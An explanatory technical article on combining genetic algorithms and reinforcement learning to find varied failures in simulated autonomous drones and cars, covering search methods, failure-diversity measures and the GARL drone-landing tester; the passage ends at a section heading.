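# Combining genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning to find diverse failures in simulated autonomous systems

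## Searching a simulator for failures with genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning

Simulation is the main way to look for faults in the software that flies a drone or drives a car before it controls a real vehicle. This software, called the system under test, runs inside a simulator, a program that computes what the vehicle's sensors would detect and how the vehicle would move. A second program, the test generator, supplies the scenarios. A scenario is one complete simulated test. It consists of scene settings that stay fixed during the run (weather, road shape, starting positions and speeds) and everything that moves. The things that move often include an adversary, a vehicle, person or animal that the test generator moves to provoke a failure. A failure is a run in which the system under test breaks a stated requirement, such as landing on the marker or not colliding.

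Many test generators use a genetic algorithm (GA), which breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones. Others use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Several research groups have combined the two, hoping to find many, varied failures.

### Why testers search

Testers need genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning because simulator runs are too slow to try every scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports search times for two driving programs. In the detailed simulator CARLA, three hours allowed 320 to 380 runs of a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, or about 30 seconds a run. A highway scenario in another simulator, BeamNG.tech, took four to six minutes a run, so six hours allowed only 60 to 90 runs. Drone simulations are no quicker. *Symmetry-Aware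 Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) follows the rules of a yearly drone-testing competition, which stops any flight at 500 seconds and limits each test generator to 100 or 200 simulated flights.

Each test case is small, with two box-shaped obstacles described by five numbers each. Random sampling finds some close passes in a space of that size. Of 2,716 random layouts, 265, or about one in ten, brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. That sampler already had considerable knowledge about awkward layouts built in, and Shrinah and colleagues expect that a purely random one would have done far worse. At the observed rate, a budget of 100 flights would yield about ten close passes, with no guarantee that they differ.

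Once an adversary can move, there are too many possible tests to run them all. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) puts one adversary car on a two-lane highway with the car under test. At each step the adversary can change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and a run lasts up to 40 steps. That makes 5^40 action sequences, or about 9 × 10^27, for a single choice of starting positions and speeds. At 30 seconds a run, they would take about 9 × 10^21 years. The count overstates the variety, since a car already in the left lane gains nothing by steering left again, but even if only one sequence in 10^20 were worth running, those runs would take more than 80 years.

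So the generator has to use the results of earlier runs to decide which ones to try next.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Sorokin and colleagues encode their pedestrian scenario as a list of just three numbers: the car's target speed, the distance between car and pedestrian at which the pedestrian starts walking, and the pedestrian's walking speed. In genetic algorithms, the list is called a chromosome and each number in it a gene. The algorithm starts with a population of 20 lists, spread evenly over the permitted ranges, and runs all 20 in the simulator.

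Each finished run gets a fitness, a score for the scenario as a whole. The natural choice here is the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run, with smaller gaps counting as fitter. A pass or fail score would give the search much less information, because runs with closest gaps of 2 metres and 20 metres would both pass, even though the 2-metre run is a far better hint about where to look. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) instead uses the total number of traffic conflicts in a scenario as the score in the first of its two stages, then hands the scenario with the most conflicts to a second stage that looks for collisions.

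Here are two invented members of the population. In the first, the car travels at 12 metres per second and the pedestrian sets off at 25 metres, walking at 1.2 metres per second; the closest gap is 4.1 metres. In the second, the car travels at 9 metres per second and the pedestrian sets off at 14 metres, walking at 1.8 metres per second; the closest gap is 2.3 metres.

The program first selects parents, usually through a tournament in which it draws a few members at random and makes the fittest a parent, so weak members keep some chance of breeding. Crossover then mixes two parents. In its simplest form, it cuts both lists at the same place and joins a piece from each, so a child might take its car speed from the first parent and the other two numbers from the second, giving 12, 14, 1.8. For continuous numbers, Sorokin and colleagues use a variant that draws the child's values from around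 those of the parents. Mutation changes a gene by a small random amount, say from 1.8 to 1.6. The simulator then runs the child's scenario. Suppose the fast car comes within 0.6 metres of the late pedestrian while still moving. This is a failure under the rule in *SimFusion*, which counts any gap of less than 1 metre while the car is moving.

Finally, the program pools parents and children and keeps the best 20 for the next generation. Each generation uses 20 runs, so the search reaches its limit of 360 runs after 18 generations.

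Genes can be elements of a scenario as well as plain numbers. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses operators that can change a car's starting position, lane, initial speed or goal lane, and crossover can swap the traffic-light settings of two scenarios.

Testers often score a run on more than one measure. Sorokin and colleagues look for small gaps at high speed, because brushing past a pedestrian is more serious at full speed than at walking pace. Adding the two scores together would require deciding how many metres of gap one metre per second is worth. NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) avoids this decision by using Pareto comparison. Under this comparison, as Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) state in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, one candidate is better than another if it scores higher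 on at least one measure and no worse on any other. Six invented runs show how this sorts a population.

| Scenario | Closest gap (m) | Car's speed at that moment (m/s) | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| C | 1.2 | 6.5 | 1 | 1.27 |
| D | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2 | not needed |
| F | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3 | not needed |

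B beats E because it has a smaller gap and a higher speed, and E beats F for the same reason. Nothing beats A, B, C or D, because in any pair of them the one with the smaller gap also has the lower speed. These four form the first non-dominated front. Once they are removed, nothing beats E, so E forms the second front and F the third. NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front.

If only three scenarios can survive, the first front is already too large, so the program uses crowding distance to decide which to drop. For each measure, it takes the difference between a scenario's two neighbours in the front and divides it by the range of the front, then adds the results. B lies between A and C, whose gaps differ by 0.7 out of a range of 2.5 (0.28) and whose speeds differ by 4.5 out of 7 (0.64), so B gets 0.92. The two ends of the front are given infinite distance and always stay. A, C and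 D survive and B drops out, even though B was a failure and neither C nor D was. *SimFusion* keeps every run in an archive, so B is not lost from the final results, but it will not breed again. Crowding distance spreads out the scores, but scenarios with very different scores can still come from the same fault in the car.

### One episode of reinforcement learning

An RL agent picks actions one at a time during a run. In this kind of testing, the agent acts as the tester by controlling the adversary, and it is rewarded when the car under test gets into trouble. The system under test may also be an RL agent, so the two are easy to confuse when reading the literature. RL was used to train both cars under test in *Dynasto*, one of the three types of driving policy attacked in *AED* (2025), and the ant-like robot that Humeniuk and colleagues sent through mazes in 2023. In each case, the system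 under test is a separate learner with its own reward, and its training ended before the tests began.

In RL, an episode is one run from start to finish. In the highway example from *Dynasto*, the agent receives the state at each step, which is eight numbers giving each car's position and velocity along and across the road. It then chooses one of the five actions, the simulator advances one step, the car under test responds, and the agent gets a reward. A simple reward, made up for illustration, would be 1 for a collision, a small positive amount for each step on which the gap narrows, and 0 otherwise. In one episode, the adversary might start 40 metres ahead in the left lane, slow down for some steps, change to the right lane in front of the other car, and slow down again. The episode ends when the cars collide, or at step 40 without a collision.

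The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy. Learning means adjusting it so that episodes bring in more reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ, the discount factor, at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.6 of its face value.

The difficulty is to get credit for the collision back to the early braking that made it possible. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest RL methods, does this with a table. For every pair of state s and action a, the table holds a number Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program corrects one entry:

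Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the entry for "slow down" in the current state is 2.0, the step earned a reward of 1, and the best entry in the next state is 4.0. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 4.0 = 4.8, and the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2.0 to 4.8, which gives 2.28. In the first episode with a crash, only the last action before the crash gains value. When a later episode passes through the state where that action was taken, the action that led there gains value too, and further episodes extend the gain to earlier actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

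Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) point out in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* that, for small problems, a table can often yield exactly the best policy. But the table quickly becomes too large. Dividing each of the eight numbers in the highway example into ten bands gives 10^8 states and hence 5 × 10^8 entries, nearly all of which the agent would never visit. Wider bands shrink the table but group together states that call for different actions.

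A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the eight numbers as input and outputs five values, one for each action. The program stores each step in a memory called a replay buffer, draws random batches from it, and computes the same target as before, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′). It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². The program usually computes y with a second copy of the network that lags behind the first, since otherwise every correction would also move the target. Because similar states give similar outputs, the agent can act sensibly in a state it has never encountered, but it loses the exactness of the table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) dates deep RL from 2015, when DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level.

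### What each method lacks alone

The GA in the pedestrian example works offline because it fixes the whole scenario before the run starts, while the RL adversary works online, choosing its next move during the run. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) use the terms this way in *GARL*. Ul Haq and colleagues instead call a test online whenever the driving software runs in a closed loop with its simulated surroundings, even if every detail of those surroundings was set in advance. By their definition, the pedestrian example would also be online testing.

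A GA can handle movement by treating the adversary's 40 actions as a chromosome of 40 genes and evolving it. But the resulting sequence is fixed, so the adversary repeats it whatever the car under test does. If that car brakes two steps earlier than it did in the parent's run, the adversary still swerves at the old moment, perhaps into an empty stretch of road. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this limit to the fitness score, which is available only after the run ends and so cannot guide changes during it.

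Surrounding cars can react to the tested car without learning. In *DynNPC* (2024), a GA sets up the scene, and the surrounding cars then respond by following driving strategies such as yielding or obstructing. Their reactions are limited to those a programmer thought of beforehand.

RL can react, but its first problem is that it needs many episodes. In *AED*, which attacks driving policies in a lightweight highway simulator, every adversary trains for 10 million steps. At 40 steps per episode, that would be 250,000 episodes, which would take about 87 days in a simulator that needs 30 seconds per episode. Liang and colleagues say RL testers struggle to converge in the time available.

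Rare rewards make this worse, as *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) shows with the task of keeping a two-jointed pendulum upright. With a reward at every step, DDPG, an RL method designed for continuous controls, solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while an evolutionary algorithm needed about 22,000. When the entire reward was withheld until the end of the episode, up to 1,000 steps later, DDPG never solved it. The evolutionary algorithm again took about 22,000 episodes, because it uses only the total reward. The comparison covers one easy control task and one RL method, so the figures will not carry over to traffic, but the same difficulty arises there because the reward for a crash comes at the end of an episode or never. Testers add a reward for closing the gap so that the agent has something to learn from before any crash.

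RL's remaining weakness, which matters most to anyone who wants different failures, is that an agent tends to settle on one. It learns to maximise its expected reward, and it gets no extra reward for finding a second way to cause a crash. Once cutting in sharply from the left works most of the time, the updates keep reinforcing it, and the share of random actions usually falls as training goes on. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) lists policy collapse and cycling between strategies among the known hazards of training RL agents against each other. RL testers also tend to train from one fixed or narrow set of starting lanes, gaps and speeds, as Humeniuk and colleagues observe in *Dynasto*, so whole regions of the scenario space are never tested. A GA can easily vary those settings, and its population can contain several quite different candidates at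 once.

### Ways of joining the two

The division of labour can run along several lines:

- The GA sets the scene and a learned policy moves the objects in it. GARL does this for drones that land on a marker.
- RL supplies part of the GA's first population, so that the search starts from something better than random scenarios. This is the idea of RIGAA, the 2023 generator of roads and mazes by Humeniuk and colleagues.
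- RL borrows the archive of many-objective search, a family of algorithms that pursue many requirements at once; the archive keeps the best test found for each requirement and directs effort to those still without a failure. MORLOT, by Ul Haq and colleagues, applies this to city driving.
- RL learns attacks first, and a GA then varies the starting conditions under which the recorded attacks play out, as DYNASTO does on the highway.
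- A GA evolves the policies themselves, with whole neural networks in place of scenarios.

Evolving the policies is older than the other designs listed. Khadka and Tumer built their 2018 method, evolutionary reinforcement learning, to overcome RL's failure on the delayed pendulum. It keeps a population of ten neural networks, each a complete policy. Each network plays at least one episode, and its fitness is the sum of its rewards. The best few pass unchanged into the next generation, and the rest go through crossover and mutation, which adds random noise to their weights. Meanwhile, all the steps that the ten networks play go into one replay buffer, from which an eleventh network learns by ordinary RL. Periodically, the program replaces the weakest of the ten with a copy of the eleventh. Selection then keeps the copy for breeding if it performs well and removes it otherwise. The combination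 solved the delayed pendulum within 10,000 episodes, while evolution alone took 22,000 and DDPG failed.

The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this method the pioneer of its line of research. A review with the same main title by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) lists more than forty algorithms that combine evolution with RL. Nearly all of that work is about training better agents.

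*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019), which tests computer games, is the relevant exception. It combines evolution and deep RL to produce game-playing agents with two objectives, to win and to explore. Some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult intermediate tasks, which random play rarely does, but an agent trained only to win misses bugs in parts of the game it has no need to visit. In tests on one simple game and two commercial combat games, *Wuji* found three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, which the games' developers confirmed. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it recognised bugs using four automatic checks derived from 1,349 real bugs. Later game-testing work at Electronic Arts kept the emphasis on exploration, using RL with rewards for coverage or novelty.

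Liang and colleagues cite both lines of work as forerunners of GARL. In driving and flight, however, recent work close to this approach trains the driver or pilot. *Interactive Motion Planning Using Genetic Enhanced Reinforcement* (2026) combines a GA with RL in a controller that turns left across dense traffic. The quadrotor study from 2025 trains drones to chase an intruder by pitting them against a growing population of rival policies. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) passes trained policies from parent to child, but it applies crossover and mutation only to the training scenes, not to the network weights. In *COvolve* (2026), which includes a driving case in CARLA, a language model rewrites the policies and environments as program code, so the policies have no weights to mutate.

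Simulation time is a likely reason why vehicle testers have preferred the other ways of combining the two methods. Each policy in a population needs at least one run per generation to measure its fitness. At 30 seconds each, the 10,000 episodes that solved the delayed pendulum would take about three and a half days, and the pendulum is far simpler than a car that brakes and changes lanes.

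## How testers measure whether failures are different

Suppose a drone fails two simulated landings. The sun is low in the first and overhead in the second, and all other settings match. Both times, a dog runs towards the marker, the drone keeps descending, and they collide. The scene settings are far apart, but fixing the drone's response to the dog would fix both failures.

Input diversity is the variety of scenarios a test generator produces, while failure diversity is the variety of ways the system under test goes wrong. Testers mainly want failure diversity, but to measure it they must first decide when two failures are the same. Measuring input diversity doesn't require that decision, which helps explain why so many studies report it.

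### Distances between scenes

Parameter distance, which Liang and colleagues use for GARL, is a measure of input diversity. Each scenario becomes a list of numbers x for the weather, the time of day, the marker's position and the moving objects. The measure is the average Euclidean distance d over all pairs of n lists:

ρ = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If three landings differ only in the marker's position, at (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8), the distances between them are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The double sum counts each pair twice and also compares each landing with itself, which adds three zeros, so ρ is 4.8/9, or 0.53. Without the zeros the average would be 0.8, but with 400 tests the zeros hardly change the result.

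The scale of each setting matters more. In GARL, positions run from −1 to 1, but weather settings run only from 0 to 0.15, to keep the weather moderate. Moving the marker across the whole map therefore changes its setting by 2, while going from clear air to the thickest permitted fog changes the fog setting by 0.15, even though a camera may well be more sensitive to the fog. The average also includes safe landings, so a generator whose failures are all alike can still get a high score if its safe landings vary widely.

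Euclidean distance needs lists of equal length, and roads can have different numbers of segments. For roads and mazes, Humeniuk and colleagues use the Jaccard distance between two lists of elements, A and B:

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two elements count as shared if all their attributes lie within set thresholds. One example road in their paper has a 15-metre straight, right-hand bends of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, and a 5-metre straight. An invented road for comparison has a 17-metre straight, a right-hand bend of 58 degrees, left-hand bends of 60 and 30 degrees, and a 30-metre straight. With thresholds of 5 metres and 5 degrees, the first two elements match. The union has 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 elements, so D is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the car leaves its lane at the first bend on both roads, the roads differ only after the point of failure. The score for a whole test suite is the average of D over all pairs.

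Another way to measure inputs is to divide the range of each setting into bins and count how many bins the tests fill. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), more than 1,000 scenarios filled all eight bins for approach angle and all nine for initial distance. Nine well-chosen scenarios could do the same and leave 63 of the 72 combinations untried. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore adds a term for pairs:

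Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

Cov_d is the share of bins filled on dimension d, w_d is that dimension's weight, and α sets the balance between single bins and pairs. The dimensions include the failure mode, so the score mixes input and failure diversity. Suppose there are two behaviours and two failure modes, and one test ends in a collision after a cut-in while another ends in a lane departure after hard braking. The tests fill all four single bins but only two of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75 when α is 0.5.

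### Where the vehicles went

Liang and colleagues also measure trajectory coverage. They divide the airspace into cells of 2 × 2 × 2 metres and count the cells that the drone enters during failing runs:

coverage = cells visited in failing runs / all cells

An airspace of 20 × 20 × 10 metres can be divided into 500 cells. A failing drone that drops straight down from ten metres visits five of them, or 1%. A second drop from that height raises the total to 2% if it happens in a different column, but adds no new cells if it happens in the same one.

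Safe runs cannot raise this score, but a generator that finds twice as many failures will tend to cover more cells even if the mix of failures is the same. Taking a long detour before a crash or hitting the same dog in another part of the map also adds cells.

Other testers compare whole trajectories. *ROMAN* (2026) uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses time to line up two trajectories, then adds up the gaps between them. The DTW distance is therefore small for two cars that make the same lane change a second apart. The distance also depends on the trajectories' length and units, so the median of 95 that *ROMAN* reports for one vehicle can be compared only with figures from the same set-up.

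*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports both the average DTW distance and the average Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two action sequences differ. The two measures can give different results. For example, an adversary that speeds up and then slows down differs at both steps from one that slows down and then speeds up, but both may end up in nearly the same place.

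### Counting kinds of failure

A simple measure of failure diversity is the share of requirements that the system violates at least once across a set of tests. Ul Haq and colleagues call this test suite effectiveness. They use six requirements: the car must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects such as signs, reach its destination in time and obey traffic lights. A suite with fifty vehicle collisions and one lane departure scores 2/6, or 0.33, while a suite of three tests in which the car violates a different requirement each time scores 3/6, or 0.5.

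Counting failures by the requirement they violate can undercount faults, because fifty vehicle collisions count once even if several different faults caused them. It can also overcount faults, as when a single fault makes a car drift out of its lane and hit a sign, which violates two requirements.

People can make finer distinctions by watching the recordings. Liang and colleagues sorted the drone's failures by hand into five types:

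- The drone lands in the wrong place because it mistakes something else for the marker.
- It does not land because it fails to detect the marker.
- It hits a fixed object, such as a branch.
- It hits a moving object.
- Its route planner crashes when an object moves beneath it.

The two dog collisions from the start of this section count once here, however far apart their parameters are. But the categories depend on who defines them. Another analyst might have split missed markers into three types, since the examples include a marker partly covered by a white object on a foggy day, one near a bench with a dark object close by, and one in extreme weather.

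### Clustering failures by their events

In DYNASTO, Humeniuk and colleagues automate much of this sorting for highway collisions. They first remove near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. They then process the remaining failures in four steps.

1. **Label each time step.** Code 6 means that the adversary cuts in ahead of the tested car, 7 that it slows down ahead in the same lane, and 1 that the tested car changes lane into an adversary alongside. Other codes cover the remaining lane changes and braking in the other lane. A step with none of these events gets 0, and the collision gets 999.
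2. **Compare the sequences.** The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Deleting the second 0 turns [0, 6, 0, 7, 7, 999] into [0, 6, 7, 7, 999], so these two are 1 edit apart. Turning the first into [0, 1, 999] takes three deletions and one substitution, so that distance is 4.
3. **Link the nearest neighbours.** Each failure becomes a point in a network, with links to the k failures closest to it. A link has weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of edits. One edit gives a weight of 0.5 and four edits give 0.2.
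4. **Find the groups.** The Leiden algorithm looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It does so by raising a score called modularity, which is the share of link weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

In an invented network of three cut-in failures and three side collisions, a link of weight 0.5 joins each pair of failures of the same type. Three links of weight 0.2 join the two groups. The total weight is 3.6, of which 3.0, or 83%, lies inside the groups. The share expected by chance is 50%, so splitting the network into these two groups gives a modularity of 0.33. Putting all six failures into one group gives 0, because all the weight would be inside by chance as well. The algorithm chooses the split because its modularity is higher.

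One weakness of the distance is that it counts quiet time steps as well as events. Adding ten zeros to the start of a sequence puts it ten edits from the original and cuts the weight between the two to 0.09, which is less than the 0.2 between a cut-in and a side collision. The network partly makes up for this, because runs with slightly different lead-ins can form a chain of close neighbours. Event codes can also clash. When two events fall in the same step, the program records the sum of their codes, so 1 and 7 are recorded as 8, which is also the code for braking in the other lane.

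The clusters still depend on human judgement, because Humeniuk and colleagues chose k and tuned the distance measure so that the output matched about 100 scenarios already labelled as seven clusters. The procedure then grouped roughly 200 unique failures per tested car into about 12 clusters. Leiden puts every failure into a cluster, so testers don't have to inspect a long list of outliers, but they may miss a rare failure inside a larger group.

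### Different scenes, same collision

Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, show how much input diversity and failure diversity can differ. They sent two simulated cars, the tested car and an adversary, into an intersection and varied the two entry times and the adversary's speed. They ran two versions of a genetic algorithm that preserves several groups of scenarios at once. One version grouped scenarios by those three parameters. The other grouped them by two angles at the moment of closest approach: the angle between the cars' headings, and the adversary's direction as seen from the tested car.

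In the run described in detail, the parameter version ended with six scenarios that had distinct parameters, but when grouped by angle they included only two kinds of collision or near-collision. The angle version found four kinds, including collisions between cars heading the same way, which the parameter version had missed. At a roundabout, the parameter version found nine distinct scenarios but again only two kinds, while the angle version found three kinds.

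The tested car in this experiment followed a fixed path at 5 metres per second and did not react to anything. The results therefore describe the geometry of collisions but do not show how many software faults caused them.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tries to distinguish failures by their causes, comparing the links that lead from a scene and an action to a violation. By this measure, a car in the opposite lane that never affects the tested car adds no variety, although it would increase parameter distance.

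### Measures borrowed from ecology

Researchers use so many measures that their results are hard to compare. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists several, including counts of failure types, variation in speeds and gaps, similarity within a dataset, and differences between distributions of behaviour. Ecologists once had the same problem, and defined dozens of diversity measures before a consensus grew around Hill numbers, according to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025).

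A Hill number gives the effective number of species in a community. If pᵢ is the share of species i, the Hill number of order q is:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The Hill number of order 0 is the number of species. Higher orders give more weight to common species, and the value at order 1 is the limit of the formula as the order, q, approaches 1. The following example replaces species with failure types and compares two hypothetical generators that each find 20 failures.

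| Generator | Failures of each type | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A plain count of types does not distinguish the two generators. Which order to use depends on the purpose. A developer who needs one example of each fault loses little by using generator B, but a tester who can inspect only a few of its failures will probably see the same fault repeatedly.

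*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports both aspects, using the share of failure clusters found and the entropy of the failures across clusters. In its question-answering tests on open-source models, random generation reached as many clusters as search, but search usually spread its failures more evenly. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) explains that the exponential of entropy gives the Hill number of order 1, which is an effective number of types. A rise in entropy from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore increases the effective number of types from 4.5 to 7.4.

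Hill numbers treat any two species as equally different. Rao's quadratic entropy, which *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) sets beside them, also uses the distance between species:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If every test is its own species with a share of 1/n, Rao's measure equals GARL's parameter distance. Javanmardi and colleagues also based their diversity measure on Rao's, but left out the comparison of each scenario with itself. Rao's ecological formula does not determine which differences matter. The two scores differ mainly in d, which compares scene settings in GARL's and collision angles in theirs.

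Diversity scores can also be misleading when test sets differ in size. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) uses the Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct items computed from their similarities. Its 120 scenarios score 22.1, against 17.0 for a rival set of 98 and 3.1 for a set of 10. The set of 10 could not have scored above 10, and it is the most varied of the three when measured by score per scenario.

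Testers can also use a method from ecology to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the Good-Turing estimator, which in its simplest form divides the number of species (here, failure types) seen exactly once by the number of samples. The estimate is 3/20, or 15%, for generator B and zero for generator A. It assumes that samples come independently from the same source, but a genetic algorithm breaks this assumption because each generation depends on the last.

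### Scoring a generator on its own target

One of the three objectives of GARL's genetic algorithm is the average distance between a scenario's settings and those of the rest of its generation. Its mutation step also draws several candidate values for a setting and keeps the one farthest from the values already present. Liang and colleagues then use the distance between settings as evidence of diversity. A high score shows that the algorithm can spread out its settings, but not that the drone fails in more ways. Trajectory coverage and the hand-sorted types are better evidence because the search did not optimize for them.

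RIGAA has the same problem, because its final diversity score uses a distance that the search also optimizes. One of its two objectives is the average Jaccard distance to the five scenarios that challenge the system most, and it removes any scenario less than 0.2 away from another. Optimizing this distance does not guarantee the highest score, since random roads score higher than RIGAA's, although they challenge the car less. Comparisons are fairest between methods that share the objective, as RIGAA and its version without RL do. Humeniuk and colleagues also report how spread out the failures are, using a separate measure from a testing competition.

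Scoring a search on the quantity it optimizes is sometimes reasonable. Ul Haq and colleagues score MORLOT on how many requirements it violates, which is also what it is designed to maximize, but testers want to find violated requirements for their own sake. Distance between scene settings, by contrast, is only a stand-in for different failures. DYNASTO avoids optimizing its own diversity measure by clustering failures only after the search has ended.

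### What a failure rate found by search means

Many papers also report a failure rate, the share of a generator's runs that end in failure. This rate does not estimate how often the vehicle would fail in use. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the same landing software on the same map failed in 2.25% to 20.60% of runs, depending on the generator.

The failure rate in use is Σ p(s) f(s), where p(s) is how often situation s occurs in use and f(s) is the chance of failure in it. A search measures Σ q(s) f(s), where q(s) is how often the generator produces that situation. Suppose a dog runs under the drone in one landing in 1,000 and causes a failure half the time, while other landings fail once in 10,000. The failure rate in use is about 0.06%. If the generator puts the dog into 40% of its runs, the measured rate will be about 20%, more than 300 times as high. A search can also underestimate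 the failure rate if it rarely tests a common situation in which the software sometimes fails.

In principle, testers could correct the figure by weighting each run by p(s)/q(s). They would need data on how often each situation occurs in use, and a search that gives every relevant situation a known chance of being tried. Testers normally don't know those chances for a genetic algorithm, because what it tries next depends on which earlier scenarios did well. They can still use the uncorrected rate to compare generators on the same software with the same budget and definition of failure, but a high rate may come from finding one failure many times.

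## Drone landing: a genetic algorithm sets the scene and a learned policy moves the obstacles

GARL (genetic algorithm-augmented reinforcement learning) tests software that lands drones on printed markers. A genetic algorithm chooses the scene settings before each flight, and a learned policy moves people, dogs and birds around the landing site during the flight. Liang and colleagues presented GARL at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. Liang, Deng and colleagues described an earlier version in *RLaGA* (2023).

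### Landing on a marker

GPS typically locates a drone to within about a metre, but some charging stations need it to land within 10 centimetres of the target. Delivery services such as Amazon Prime Air and Zipline therefore use GPS to reach the landing site and cameras for the final descent, according to *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The cameras look for a marker on the ground, usually a square black-and-white pattern that encodes an identity number.

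In GARL's simulations, the drone flies towards a GPS coordinate and looks for the marker on the way. The marker's centre can be up to 7.5 metres from that coordinate. Once the software confirms the marker's position, the drone stops flying to the coordinate and descends onto the marker. The run ends when the drone lands or collides, or when its software crashes.

Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related landing system in more detail in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*. If the drone finds no marker at the coordinate, it searches in a spiral. When it finds one, it hovers and checks several camera frames before descending. They also report a weakness in EGO-Planner, a route planner that considers only nearby obstacles. Above woodland, it sometimes chose a path through branches that the sensors had not yet detected, and the drone could become trapped in a tree.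 The most advanced system that Liang and colleagues tested uses the same planner, so a test generator can target either marker detection or the route down to the marker.

A run counts as a failure if the drone collides with something or lands more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre. Liang and colleagues chose this distance limit with GPS accuracy in mind, but it is lenient. The marker is 1.5 metres wide and the simulated drone is 1 metre wide, so a drone that lands 1.3 metres to one side misses the marker completely and still passes.

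### What the genetic algorithm controls

Each scene is a chromosome with three groups of genes. The example values in this table are invented.

| Group | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | dust, fog, rain, snow, wet road, falling leaves, leaves on the road, snow on the road, position of the sun | fog 0.05, low sun, everything else near 0 |
| Marker | position on the map (x, y) | 0.4, −0.2 |
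| Moving objects | type, starting point and speed of each | a dog that starts 6 metres east of the marker and runs at 3 metres per second |

The settings affect different parts of the landing software. Fog and falling leaves degrade the camera image, while snow or leaves on the road can cover the marker itself. A wet road slightly changes the colour of the ground. The marker's position determines whether it lies in shadow or glare. An object's starting point and speed determine when it can reach the drone. The policy controls where the object goes during the flight, so no gene encodes its path after the start.

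After each run, the scene gets three scores. Higher is better for the search on all of them:

- **Distance to landing** is how far from the marker the drone came down.
- **Time to landing** is how long the landing took. Hovering uses a lot of power, and Liang and colleagues cite a delivery drone, the Wingcopter, that can fly like a helicopter for only two minutes.
- **Diversity** is parameter distance worked out for a single scene, as the average distance from its settings to those of its generation.

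NSGA-II, which sorts scenes without combining their scores into one number, then picks the survivors. *RLaGA* had no diversity score and added the distance from the marker in metres to the landing time in seconds. A drone that landed 3 metres off target after 40 seconds scored 43, while one that landed on the marker after 50 seconds scored 50, so the search ranked the successful landing above the failed one. Under NSGA-II, neither scene beats the other on both scores, so both can survive.

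The earlier fitness also included a term equal to 1 divided by the policy's total reward. The reward was higher when an object hid more of the marker, so the term was largest when the object hid the marker least. This worked against the policy's purpose, but only slightly, because the term could never exceed 1. GARL leaves the term out, so the fitness now depends only on the landing and the settings.

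None of the three scores directly rewards a collision. Suppose the drone hits a dog half a metre above the centre of the marker. If distance and time are measured at the collision, the scene would score poorly on both, because the drone is very close to its target and the flight has been short. A slow landing 1 metre off target would score higher on both, although it is not a failure. Unless the program scores collisions specially, the collision scene survives only if its settings are unusual.

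The diversity score compares a scene only with others in its current generation, so settings that the search tried and dropped in earlier generations count as new if they return.

### How mutation spreads the settings

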